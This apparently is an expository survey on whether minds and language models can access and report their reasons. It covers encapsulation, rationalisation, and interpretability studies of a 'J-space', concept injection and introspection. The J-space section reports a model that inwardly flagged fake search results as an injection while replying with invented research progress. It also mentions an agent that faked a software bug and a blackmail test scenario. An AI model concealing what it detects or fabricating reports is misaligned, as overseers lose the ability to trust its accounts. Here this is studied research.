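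Blindsight is a useful test because patients often guess correctly what is in their blind field. In an exchange with a reader, Smithies accepted that a patient can come to know that there is an X in the blind field, but only by inference. The patient notices an inclination to guess "X", knows that such guesses are generally reliable, and concludes that there is probably an X. On this account, the unconscious perception itself does not justify the belief. The reader objected that this shows only that patients have to learn how reliable their unconscious perception is, and that it might count as evidence once they have. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, so further experiments on patients' guesses are unlikely to decide between them.

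### Reasons that a person has but cannot use

In *Encapsulated Failures*, Jenkin (2025) proposes that a person has a reason if they can use it, in some part of the mind, to guide their inferences or actions. This condition does not mention consciousness. Jenkin does not extend it to information that an encapsulated system stores and never passes on, so it does not support counting the measurements of Anna's face as a reason. The patient D.F., who could post a card through a slot but could not state the slot's angle, is a less clear case. The angle guided the movement, but it is debatable whether D.F. used it or only a process in D.F.'s brain did.

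Jenkin is mainly interested in people who can state their reasons but cannot use them when making a relevant judgment. Someone with *imposter phenomenon*, a lasting sense of being unworthy despite success, may be well aware of their accomplishments in some contexts. They can list them on a CV, or work out that they have won more awards than their colleagues. If asked whether they were good at their job, they could give excellent reasons for saying yes. But as Jenkin describes the case, they cannot respond to this information when they judge their own worth.

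Jenkin's explanation is that the process producing the judgement is encapsulated. Jenkin thinks a similar account probably applies to inaccessibility, where general reasoning cannot reach information inside such a process.

To decide whether such a person is irrational, Jenkin starts from the principle that people's beliefs should respond to all the relevant reasons they have. *Lenience* is Jenkin's name for the view that this principle does not apply when encapsulation prevents a belief from responding to a reason. *Austerity* is the opposite view that the principle still applies, so a belief that fails to respond to a reason because of encapsulation is as irrational as one that fails to respond because the person is lazy.

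Jenkin rejects both views because neither fits our judgements about a range of examples. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He had presumably learned these things in different contexts and never put them together. That hardly excuses the contradiction, which he could remove by attending to it. But someone who looks at a pencil in a glass of water and briefly believes that it is bent, despite knowing about refraction, does not seem irrational.

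Jenkin therefore proposes that when encapsulation keeps a belief from responding to a reason, the belief is less irrational the more encapsulated the system that produced it. Only perfect encapsulation would excuse the belief completely, and Jenkin thinks this rarely if ever occurs. The person who cannot use their accomplishments is thus somewhat irrational and partly excused.

How much encapsulation excuses an irrational state depends on the process that produced it. Jenkin compares two employees who have both had excellent reviews. One believes they are doing well but feels anxious and inadequate. The other feels confident but keeps believing they are about to be fired. Jenkin finds the second employee's belief more irrational than the first employee's anxiety, because emotion is more encapsulated than belief.

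A defender of Lenience would answer that nobody can be required to do the impossible. If a person's accomplishments cannot affect how they judge themselves today, today's judgement is not irrational for leaving those accomplishments out. Jenkin replies that encapsulated systems can usually come to respond to such information over time. Therapy can change how people feel about their work, and chess players who know the rules gradually learn to see the available moves at a glance. The defender can accept this and say that the person ought to seek therapy. Someone who had already started would then be doing all that rationality requires, even if their self-judgement had not yet changed.

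A defender of Austerity would say that Jenkin has confused an excuse with a justification. Encapsulation may make a person less blameworthy for holding a belief, but it does not make the belief fit their evidence any better. This objection is hard to answer with examples, because a reader who finds the encapsulated belief less irrational may just be blaming the person less. Jenkin acknowledges that our intuitions might not match what rationality requires.

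### Rationalisation as a useful fiction

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that a false account of one's reasons can still be useful. Cushman describes rationalisation as acting, then constructing the beliefs and desires that would have made the action reasonable, and often adopting them. The resulting explanation is false if the action came from instinct, habit or a social norm.

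An infant who crawls to the edge of a drop pulls back by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then infers from its own retreat that heights are dangerous, that belief is true, but it doesn't explain why the infant pulled back. In Cushman's view, the infant is not just lucky to reach a true belief, because natural selection shaped the instinct to protect infants from real dangers.

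Social norms can contain useful information in the same way. In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women from eating certain seafood, most of which is toxic. Most women avoid it simply because of the taboo. A woman who concludes that she avoids it because it is dangerous is wrong about why she avoided it in the past, but she can now work out that she shouldn't feed it to her baby or to someone who is ill.

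Many false beliefs would explain the same behaviour equally well. For example, someone who recoils from a snake could conclude that snakes shoot crossbows. Cushman proposes that rationalisation roughly follows Bayes' rule, by which the probability of a belief given an action is proportional to the probability of the action given the belief, times the belief's prior probability. Believing that snakes bite and believing that they shoot crossbows would both make recoiling likely, but anyone who knows a little about animals will give biting a far higher prior probability.

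Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, accept that rationalisation sometimes makes beliefs more accurate, but doubt that this is its main benefit. They suggest that it makes people more predictable, and therefore more attractive partners for the close cooperation that human societies depend on. A person who has adopted a reason for what they did is likely to act on it again, whether or not it was their actual reason the first time.

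Some of the evidence Cushman cites fits this suggestion at least as well. In a 2010 experiment, researchers tricked people into believing they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. People who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more. Since they had not really made the choice, it contained no information about which country would suit them, but their new preference would make their next choice consistent with the supposed one. Cushman can reply that a generally useful process will sometimes misfire, especially when experimenters deceive people. A better test would be whether people who rationalise a useful habit then make better decisions in new situations, as the Fijian mother would, or only more consistent ones.

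## Language models: which internal steps can be put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, read and changed a model's activations to find which intermediate representations it can put into words. They report that these representations make up a small part of the model's activity, which they call the *J-space*, and that the model needs them for reasoning it never writes down. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

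### The Jacobian lens

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a list of numbers, called its activation, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed table of numbers to score every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it next. Activations in earlier layers translate into words less directly, because later layers have yet to add to them.

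The *Jacobian lens* estimates which words an earlier activation inclines the model to say. Suppose a researcher slightly increases one number in the activation at layer ℓ and token t. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final activations, both at that token and at later ones. Small changes have roughly proportional effects, so a table of rates can describe them, with one entry for the effect of each number in the early activation on each number in the final one. Mathematicians call such a table a Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues computed it for a thousand short passages of ordinary text and took the average:

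J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ]

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the final activation at the same token or a later one. E stands for the average over passages and over both positions. To read an activation, a researcher multiplies it by this table and then applies the model's usual conversion into words:

scores = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) · h(ℓ, t) ) )

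W is the model's fixed table, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later.

The average matters because the same information has different effects in different texts. Making an activation slightly more spider-like might raise the score of "eight" in a question about legs, but raise the score of "scream" in a story about a frightened child. Such effects tend to cancel out across passages, whereas a tendency to output "spider" should recur in many of them. The average therefore identifies what the model is ready to output as a word and leaves out most of how it is using the information at that moment.

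An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer's activation. In one question, the answer was "red" and the unspoken step was "Mars". Because of its training, the tuned lens gave "red" from early on and mostly missed "Mars". The Jacobian lens gave "Mars" first and "red" later.

Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to a pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers in an activation. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding together a few of these patterns, typically up to 25. The same numbers also carry everything else the model represents, so the J-space is not a separate region of the network. Its patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in those numbers.

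### Changing what a model reports

In the simplest test, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high on the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model answered "Rugby". The method partly guarantees this result, since it selects patterns by their effect on what the model says.

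A more informative test compared the J-space with the rest of what the model represents about the same concept. The researchers recorded the model's activation after a request to talk about the concept, then subtracted the average activation for a hundred other concepts. They split the result into a part inside the J-space, which carried only 6 or 7% of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength. Even that effect disappeared when they held the relevant J-space patterns fixed, so it depended on later layers writing the concept back into the J-space. They found a similar contrast when they inserted a concept and asked the model whether it had detected one.

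Most of what the model represents about a concept can therefore be decoded, but it has almost no influence on this kind of report unless it enters the J-space.

### Steps that the model uses without saying them

The researchers gave the model the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which it completed with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but it ranked high on the lens in the middle layers. The researchers then measured how strongly each activation contained the spider pattern and the ant pattern, and swapped the two strengths. An activation with 5 units of spider and 1 of ant would then have 1 of spider and 5 of ant, and nothing else in it would change. After the swap, the model answered "6".

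They repeated this with 50 questions that each required an unspoken step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fit the replacement became the model's top answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures are hard to interpret because the model may have reached those answers without the J-space, or the lens may have identified the pattern too imprecisely for the swap to work.

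To test whether the J-space has a special role in reasoning, the researchers derived a pattern for each unspoken step without using the lens. They averaged the model's activations over several prompts that hinted at the same thing in different ways, then split the average, as before, into a J-space part and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping the lens's own patterns (60%). Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of trials, although the remainder carried most of the variation. That rate fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space.

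This result is stronger evidence than the one about report, because the lens's definition doesn't guarantee that a pattern which makes the model say "spider" will also determine how many legs it counts. Sackur and Dehaene proposed that, in people, passing an intermediate result from one operation to another depends on conscious processing, which also makes the result reportable. Gurnee and colleagues have found a comparable link in a language model, and were able to test it by replacing the intermediate result itself.

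The model can also use the same pattern to answer different questions. When the researchers replaced the France pattern with the one for China, the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. They tried 192 swaps among countries, months, animals and numbers, of which 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the representation it uses for a number may not match the pattern for the corresponding word.

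An unspoken step can also be a plan. The model completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" before the model had started that line. Replacing this planned word with "light" made the line end in "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it.

The model could put a step in the J-space into words, but it may not do so. During a safety test, an automated auditor gave Opus 4.5 made-up search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded the team that studies how its models work. While the model processed these results, the highest-ranked words on the lens included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model's reply did not mention the results and instead described research progress it had invented. Someone who read only the reply would not have learned that the model had registered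 the results as fake.

If report and silent reasoning share the J-space, training a model to say something should affect its reasoning even when it isn't asked to speak. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 during thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reasoning based on ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an AI agent had faked a software bug and had to summarise its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 patterns for words related to ethics and reflection brought the score back to 0.22, but had no effect on the untrained model. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he admires the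 training method but points out that various theories of how models work could have suggested it, so its success only weakly supports this one.

### A line length that appears when someone asks for it

Printed text often has lines of roughly equal length. To continue such a text with line breaks in the right places, a model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. Dehaene and Naccache note that earlier research had shown that language models keep this count.

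Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eleven passages of this kind with three tasks. When it only had to continue the passage, it broke the lines in about the right place, but almost no numbers appeared on the lens. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at many points. In one example the model answered "46". When they asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more points, although the model never had to write one. It answered "F", for "forty-six". The researchers then replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties. The two answers changed to "65" and "S", but the line breaks did not move.

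The lens could evidently detect these numbers, so their absence during ordinary continuation is evidence that the model was using a count in a form it could not report. The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because the J-space contained almost no count for the swap to change.

In this case, the model's access to the line length depends on the task. The length is the same low-level fact in all three conditions, and the model can report it when a question requires it. Fodor predicted that access would depend instead on how far a representation is from the final output. The result is closer to Ericsson and Simon's view that access depends on attention and practice.

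The representation that the model reports may not be the one that controls its line breaks. When someone asks for the count, the model may create a second representation that it can put into words, while the first still controls the line breaks. The same uncertainty arose for phoneticians who learn to hear details of speech that most people miss. One could test this by asking the model to state the count and continue the passage in a single reply, then changing only the count in the J-space. If the model stated the new count and still broke the lines correctly, the two representations would be separate.

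### A language that the model names wrongly and writes correctly

An experiment with eight passages in various languages comes closer to that test, because the name of the language was in the J-space whatever the task. After a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the Spanish pattern with the French one throughout the question. The model then said the passage was in French when asked to identify the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. It also gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for "hello", and "Franc" instead of "Peseta" as the currency before the euro. But when the researchers asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

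The answers about Hugo and the franc show that the model drew further conclusions from the altered information. They matter more than the answer "French", because the swap might only have made that word more likely. The researchers did not change the passage, so the model could still use the Spanish text to continue it. It could also have used that text to name the language, but its answer followed the swapped pattern.

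"Spanish" appeared on the lens about equally often in every task, but only some tasks depended on it, and writing in Spanish was not one of them. So finding a step in the J-space doesn't show that the model's behaviour depends on it, even if the model would readily mention that step when asked.

One task makes it harder to separate report from routine processing. The model had to say whether a passage switched languages partway through, and even after the swap it correctly answered "Yes" for a Spanish passage containing a French sentence. Since this is an explicit answer to a question about the text, the model can apparently report a change of language without relying on the J-space's label for the original language.

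The label can also change while the underlying representation barely changes. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was in Python, "python" rose sharply on the lens. A separate measure of how the model represented the code, with the J-space part removed, barely moved, although it did move when the code really was Python. They got similar results when they asked the model to imagine a different verb tense, part of speech or capitalisation.

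### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly, removing its ten strongest patterns at every token across a range of layers. They left in place the patterns for words the model was about to write, since removing those would have interfered with its output instead of its reasoning. They then compared the model's performance on fourteen tasks with its normal performance and with that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

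| Result of removing the J-space patterns | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost no loss, even with the heaviest removal | Multiple-choice questions; finding the odd one out; finding an answer in a passage; judging whether a text is positive or negative; judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
| Performance well below that of Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions; analogies; trivia questions; summaries; translation; decoding a simple cipher; writing sonnets |
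| Much smaller loss when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly | School mathematics problems |

With the heaviest removal, the model got almost none of the two-step questions right. Its predictions of ordinary text changed much less. Where they did change, the model often lost track of something it had worked out from the context, such as the historical setting of a quotation, and continued the text more generically. The mathematics result suggests that once the model has written down an intermediate result, it can read it back and no longer has to hold it in the J-space.

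The removal also made the model's language more detached and mechanical when it was asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, though it still wrote fluently. The same change occurred when it described someone opening a letter from a person they had not heard from in years. The removal seems to have impaired its ability to write about anyone's experience, so the change in its own narrative may not show that such narratives normally draw on the model's access to its own states.

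Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model needs the J-space to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context requires, but not for automatic processing. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need it, and their results show why prediction is difficult. Anthropic's summary of the research lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space. Multiple-choice knowledge questions fit this description, but trivia questions do not. Naming the capital of France is very simple recall, yet swapping the France pattern changed the answer. If "automatic" just means that the model can still do a task after the J-space is removed, as the researchers propose at one point, then automatic tasks don't need the J-space by definition. A similar problem arises when a module's output is defined as whatever people can report.

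### What the lens can miss

The lens has one pattern for each token, so it can identify only concepts that a single token can express. When a model reads emails that give it an opportunity for blackmail, the lens may show only "black", leaving the researcher to guess the rest. The team built an extended version with patterns for about 12,700 words of any length, which identified "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" where the original showed fragments. The researchers could also use it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the model's internal processing, which changed the composer's nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the extended version sometimes showed the final answer too early.

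The lens also lists words without showing how they are related. The list "spider", "legs" and "eight" would be the same whether the model represented a spider as having eight legs or represented the three separately, though a reader will assume the former. At some points the list makes no sense, and the researchers don't know why.

The lens finds almost nothing intelligible in roughly the first third of the layers. A follower of Fodor might see these layers as the machine counterpart of early perceptual levels that nobody can report. The researchers leave open whether the layers contain nothing the model could say or whether the lens cannot read them. The lens could fail there because it relies on the average relation between each layer and the final one, and the early layers are the furthest from it.

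### Whether the J-space is a global workspace

The paper's title claims that the model has a global workspace like the one Baars proposed for the brain. Dehaene and Naccache largely agree and call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They are particularly struck that this structure emerged in training without anyone designing it, and suggest that both brains and machines may arrive at it because it is a good way to reuse intermediate results. They had discussed the work in progress with the Anthropic team and suggested several of the later experiments.

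One test was based on experiments that tested whether people can deliberately avoid a response, which is thought to require consciousness more than giving the response does. The researchers gave the model sentences that implied a concept, such as France in a description of a trip involving croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. When they removed the France pattern from the earlier layers of the J-space, the model could still name France, but it became about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country.

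Dehaene and Naccache's main reservation concerns ignition, the sudden all-or-none response that they regard as a sign of entry into the human workspace. In reply, the team ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of the inputs for two countries. In early layers, the J-space activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this resembles ignition but still consider ignition incompletely demonstrated. They would like a test that varies the strength of a stimulus, such as the contrast of an image. The activation outside the J-space also settled on one country, only slightly later, so the sudden shift is not unique to the J-space.

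They also thought that 25 active patterns was a lot compared with the capacity of human working memory, but many of those patterns are near-synonyms or related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. Doing two tasks at once sometimes caused interference. The model could hold two concepts at once with almost no interference, but when it did arithmetic while concentrating on a concept, the answer reached the top of the lens in 72% of trials, down from 95%.

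Another difference is that the theory predicts specialised neurons for the brain's workspace, while the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. Brain activity can also keep a thought going by circulating between areas, but information passes through a model's layers only once for each token. The model can partly make up for this by reading what it has already written. Dehaene and Naccache don't think these differences rule out conscious processing in a machine. They add that a model without a body or lasting memories of its conversations probably has a very different sense of self, if it has one.

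In a second commentary, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about the structure itself. They distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has. The strongest is that the stream is a global workspace, which connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them. They find the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second.

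One of the doubts Butlin and colleagues raise concerns the evidence for broadcasting. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's later layers amplify J-space patterns up to about ten times as much as random ones, and that some components specialise in copying them from one token to another. Butlin and colleagues reply that the lens selects patterns with large effects on the model's output, so we should expect them to be influential inside the model too. The patterns might have this influence in different ways, without a common mechanism.

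The third claim requires modules, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have not shown that the processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated ones. This limits how much the research can help settle whether encapsulation explains inaccessibility. The count that controls line breaks is inaccessible until someone asks for it, but nobody has tested whether the process that uses it is encapsulated. One test would be to give the model relevant information, such as that the page is wider than the earlier lines suggest, and see whether the line breaks move.

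### Replication, and the order of the steps

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Nanda concludes that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens is a useful but imperfect way to read it. He has no strong opinion on whether this memory should be compared to a global workspace.

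The details replicated unevenly. Swapping patterns changed Qwen's reports only weakly. The experiments on unspoken English words during tasks in other languages worked well, and instructing the model to hold something in mind had moderate success. The experiments on planned rhymes and on arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks this could be because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a less capable model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language models' internals, also shows "spiders" as the top word on the lens when Qwen answers the question about legs. This confirms that the step can be decoded in another model, but not that the answer depends on it.

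Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen gave different results on two-step questions. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model could first identify France and then look up its capital. If it does, swapping France for another country should change the answer at a stage where swapping Paris for another city does not yet work. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer. In Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout than swapping the intermediate step.

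Nanda suggests that Qwen may not have taken two steps. "Champagne" might activate a general pattern for French things while the rest of the sentence activates one for capital cities, and together they could yield "Paris" without the model identifying France first. He thinks the questions were too easy because they used pairs, such as France and Paris, that are closely related in the model's representations. If so, "France" could still appear on the lens as a by-product of the general French pattern.

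When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 all began rising in the lens's ranking at about the same depth. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight percentage points deeper into the network, and 49 reached it in the final layers. Researchers then altered the activations at different depths and confirmed that the calculation depended on the results in this order. But because the numbers began rising together, a list of words on the lens isn't enough by itself to establish which step came first, or whether one led to another.

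Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's group also found that the lens often gave phrases meaning "what does this mean" when the model read an ambiguous sentence, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." The original research had not found this. Qwen normally recognised the pun, but when the researchers suppressed these phrases, it was more likely to miss it and list the benefits of eating eggs. The phrases make Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between the contents of thought and its processes less clear, since they seem to name an operation the model is carrying out. The evidence is preliminary. It comes from six prompts chosen because the phrases were prominent in them, and suppressing a pattern strongly enough to change a model's answer can also disrupt unrelated processing.

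## Whether a language model's self-report depends on its internal state

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern, the model named rugby as the sport it had thought of. Its answer depended on its internal state, as does everything else a model writes. For example, strengthening the pattern for "bread" would also make a model more likely to put bread on a shopping list, which is not a self-report. Researchers disagree about what else a self-report requires.

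### Lindsey's four criteria

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for introspection, including accuracy, grounding and internality. *Accuracy* requires the model's description of its state to be true. *Grounding* requires the description to depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model may truthfully call itself a neural network, but the statement is ungrounded if the model only learned to say so in training. *Internality* rules out a model working out its state by reading what it has already written, much as someone might reread their own rambling emails and conclude that they were tired.

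*Metacognitive representation* is the hardest criterion to test. It requires the model to register something about its state, such as that it is having a thought about love, before or while it reports that state. Suppose a researcher strengthens a pattern in the model that makes it more likely to write "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin with "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that had become the most likely next word. It would not have registered anything about its state until it finished the sentence.

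### Concept injection

*Concept injection* tests whether a model notices a change that an experimenter makes to its activations. To find a pattern for bread, Lindsey took the activation after a request to talk about bread and subtracted an average for other words, as Gurnee and colleagues did. In a new conversation, the experimenter explains that researchers can inject thoughts into the model, then asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. From just before this question until the end of the answer, the experimenter adds the bread pattern to the activations at one layer:

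h′ = h + α · v

Here h is the normal activation, v is the pattern, and α is the injection strength. The conversation's text stays the same.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the injected concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own words rather than from its internal state. At the best injection strength and layer (about two thirds of the way through the network), Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the models tested, and Anthropic has since released more capable ones.

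The yes-or-no question is meant to test for metacognitive representation. A bread pattern should incline the model to write "bread", but there is no obvious reason for it to make "yes" more likely. Lindsey checked whether the patterns made the model more likely to say yes in general by injecting them during unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and it did not say yes more often. Another possibility was that the model said yes because that allowed it to talk about bread. When the instructions let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have found the metacognitive representation itself.

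The model did not report most injections. In one trial with the concept "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When the experimenter asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed. The model also described how the thoughts felt, for example as overly intense, but Lindsey warns that it may have made these details up.

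A further experiment resembles choice blindness, in which people defended choices they had not made. The experimenter inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When the experimenter also injected a pattern representing "bread" into the activations that came before the word, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. The model could have checked whether the word matched what it had been representing, without remembering an intention.

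### Noticing a disturbance without identifying it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models can detect that a concept has been injected without being able to identify it. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9% of trials. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

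In Qwen's responses that reported detecting a thought and named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. Apple was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a mechanism sensitive to content should produce near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". On their account, the models detect only that something is odd, and they sometimes name the right concept because the injected pattern makes that word a more likely output.

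The wrong guesses alone do not show that detection and identification are separate, because a mechanism that either read the concept perfectly or failed completely would also leave the model to fall back on a favourite word when it failed. Two other tests by Lederman and Mahowald support the separation. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it named the concept much less often, but its detection of injections did not change in the same way. When they made the model acknowledge the instructions with the concept word itself ("Bread.") instead of "Ok.", its rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by at most 11.4.

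They also found that part of the detection rate reflects a tendency to answer yes to strange questions. At one layer where Qwen did well, a strong injection led it to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection.

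A model's answers may still carry some information about the content of its internal state. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation and then asked a smaller Qwen model about them. The model nearly always denied any injection, although its middle layers carried a clear signal of it that weakened towards the end of the network. When the researchers first gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. The information its answers carried about which of nine concepts had been injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give about 3.2 bits if the concepts were equally likely.

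Lederman and Mahowald reply that this design does not clearly separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to say it. But they found a similar suppressed signal in their own models. On trials where the models answered "No", the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times as much as without an injection. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has no information about the injection.

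### Privileged access and second-order computation

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must require privileged access, meaning that nobody could produce it from the input alone. It must also come from *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about one of its own representations instead of just using it. They compare this with computer programs. Every program uses the values stored in memory, but some can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

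Two earlier experiments fail the first condition. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model. After seeing labelled examples, the model labelled new sentences better than chance. But the activations depend on the sentences, so the model might have learned what the sentences in each group had in common. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the representations of the words before any layer had processed them, and these classifiers did at least as well as the model. When the researchers used labels based on an arbitrary feature of the activations, unrelated to meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always choosing the more common label.

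The other experiment, by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, used texts that contradicted facts a model had learned, such as a text stating that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict which of three categories described how strongly its own layers favoured each answer. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the true answer and 54% about the false one. Singh and colleagues gave a classifier only two words from each example, such as "France" and "Rome", and it scored 50% and 55%. The model's accuracy therefore does not show that its predictions depended on how its layers handled the conflict.

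Concept injection passes this test because the text is identical with and without the injection. But Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's trials, "someone has altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are always true together, so a correct answer cannot show which of them the model detected. To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

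Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's result, but they also classified many gaslight trials as injections. At first, the only other option was that nothing had happened. Even when the researchers added a third option for manipulation through the text, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention.

The models were evidently bad at identifying the source of the disturbance. But a model that has read that it is obsessed with bread may really be in an unusual state, so it could correctly report that state while misidentifying its cause. Similarly, the women who kept mood diaries knew their moods but were often mistaken about what influenced them. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They conclude that passing Lindsey's test does not establish that a model monitors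 its states, even if some models do.

They add that no measure of accuracy could show whether a model represents its internal state as a state. A short program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain size would often be right without doing so. To find out whether a model does more than this program, researchers have to examine how it produces its reports.

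### How models detect an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the process in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They broke the computation within layers into *features*, components that each respond to particular kinds of input. Some features in the later layers, called *gates*, push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when nothing unusual has happened. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of *evidence carriers* each respond to certain kinds of disturbance. Together they suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes".

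When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Giving a model with no injection the gate levels from injection trials made it claim an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming the concept: when the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer so that it had to name something, the reset lowered its accuracy only from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detection and identification are largely separate.

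The gates also make it less likely that the injected patterns simply push the model towards "yes". If a pattern did this, reversing it should push the model towards "no". Macar and colleagues took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in both directions. For 23.3% of these pairs, the model reported an injection in both directions.

Gemma gained this ability only in its later stages of training. The version that had only learned to predict text reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, the ability appeared with *preference training*, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training can also make models reluctant to report what they detect. When the researchers removed the pattern behind Gemma's refusals, detection at a lower injection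 strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. As with the blindsight patients, a low rate of reported awareness may partly reflect a strict standard for saying yes.

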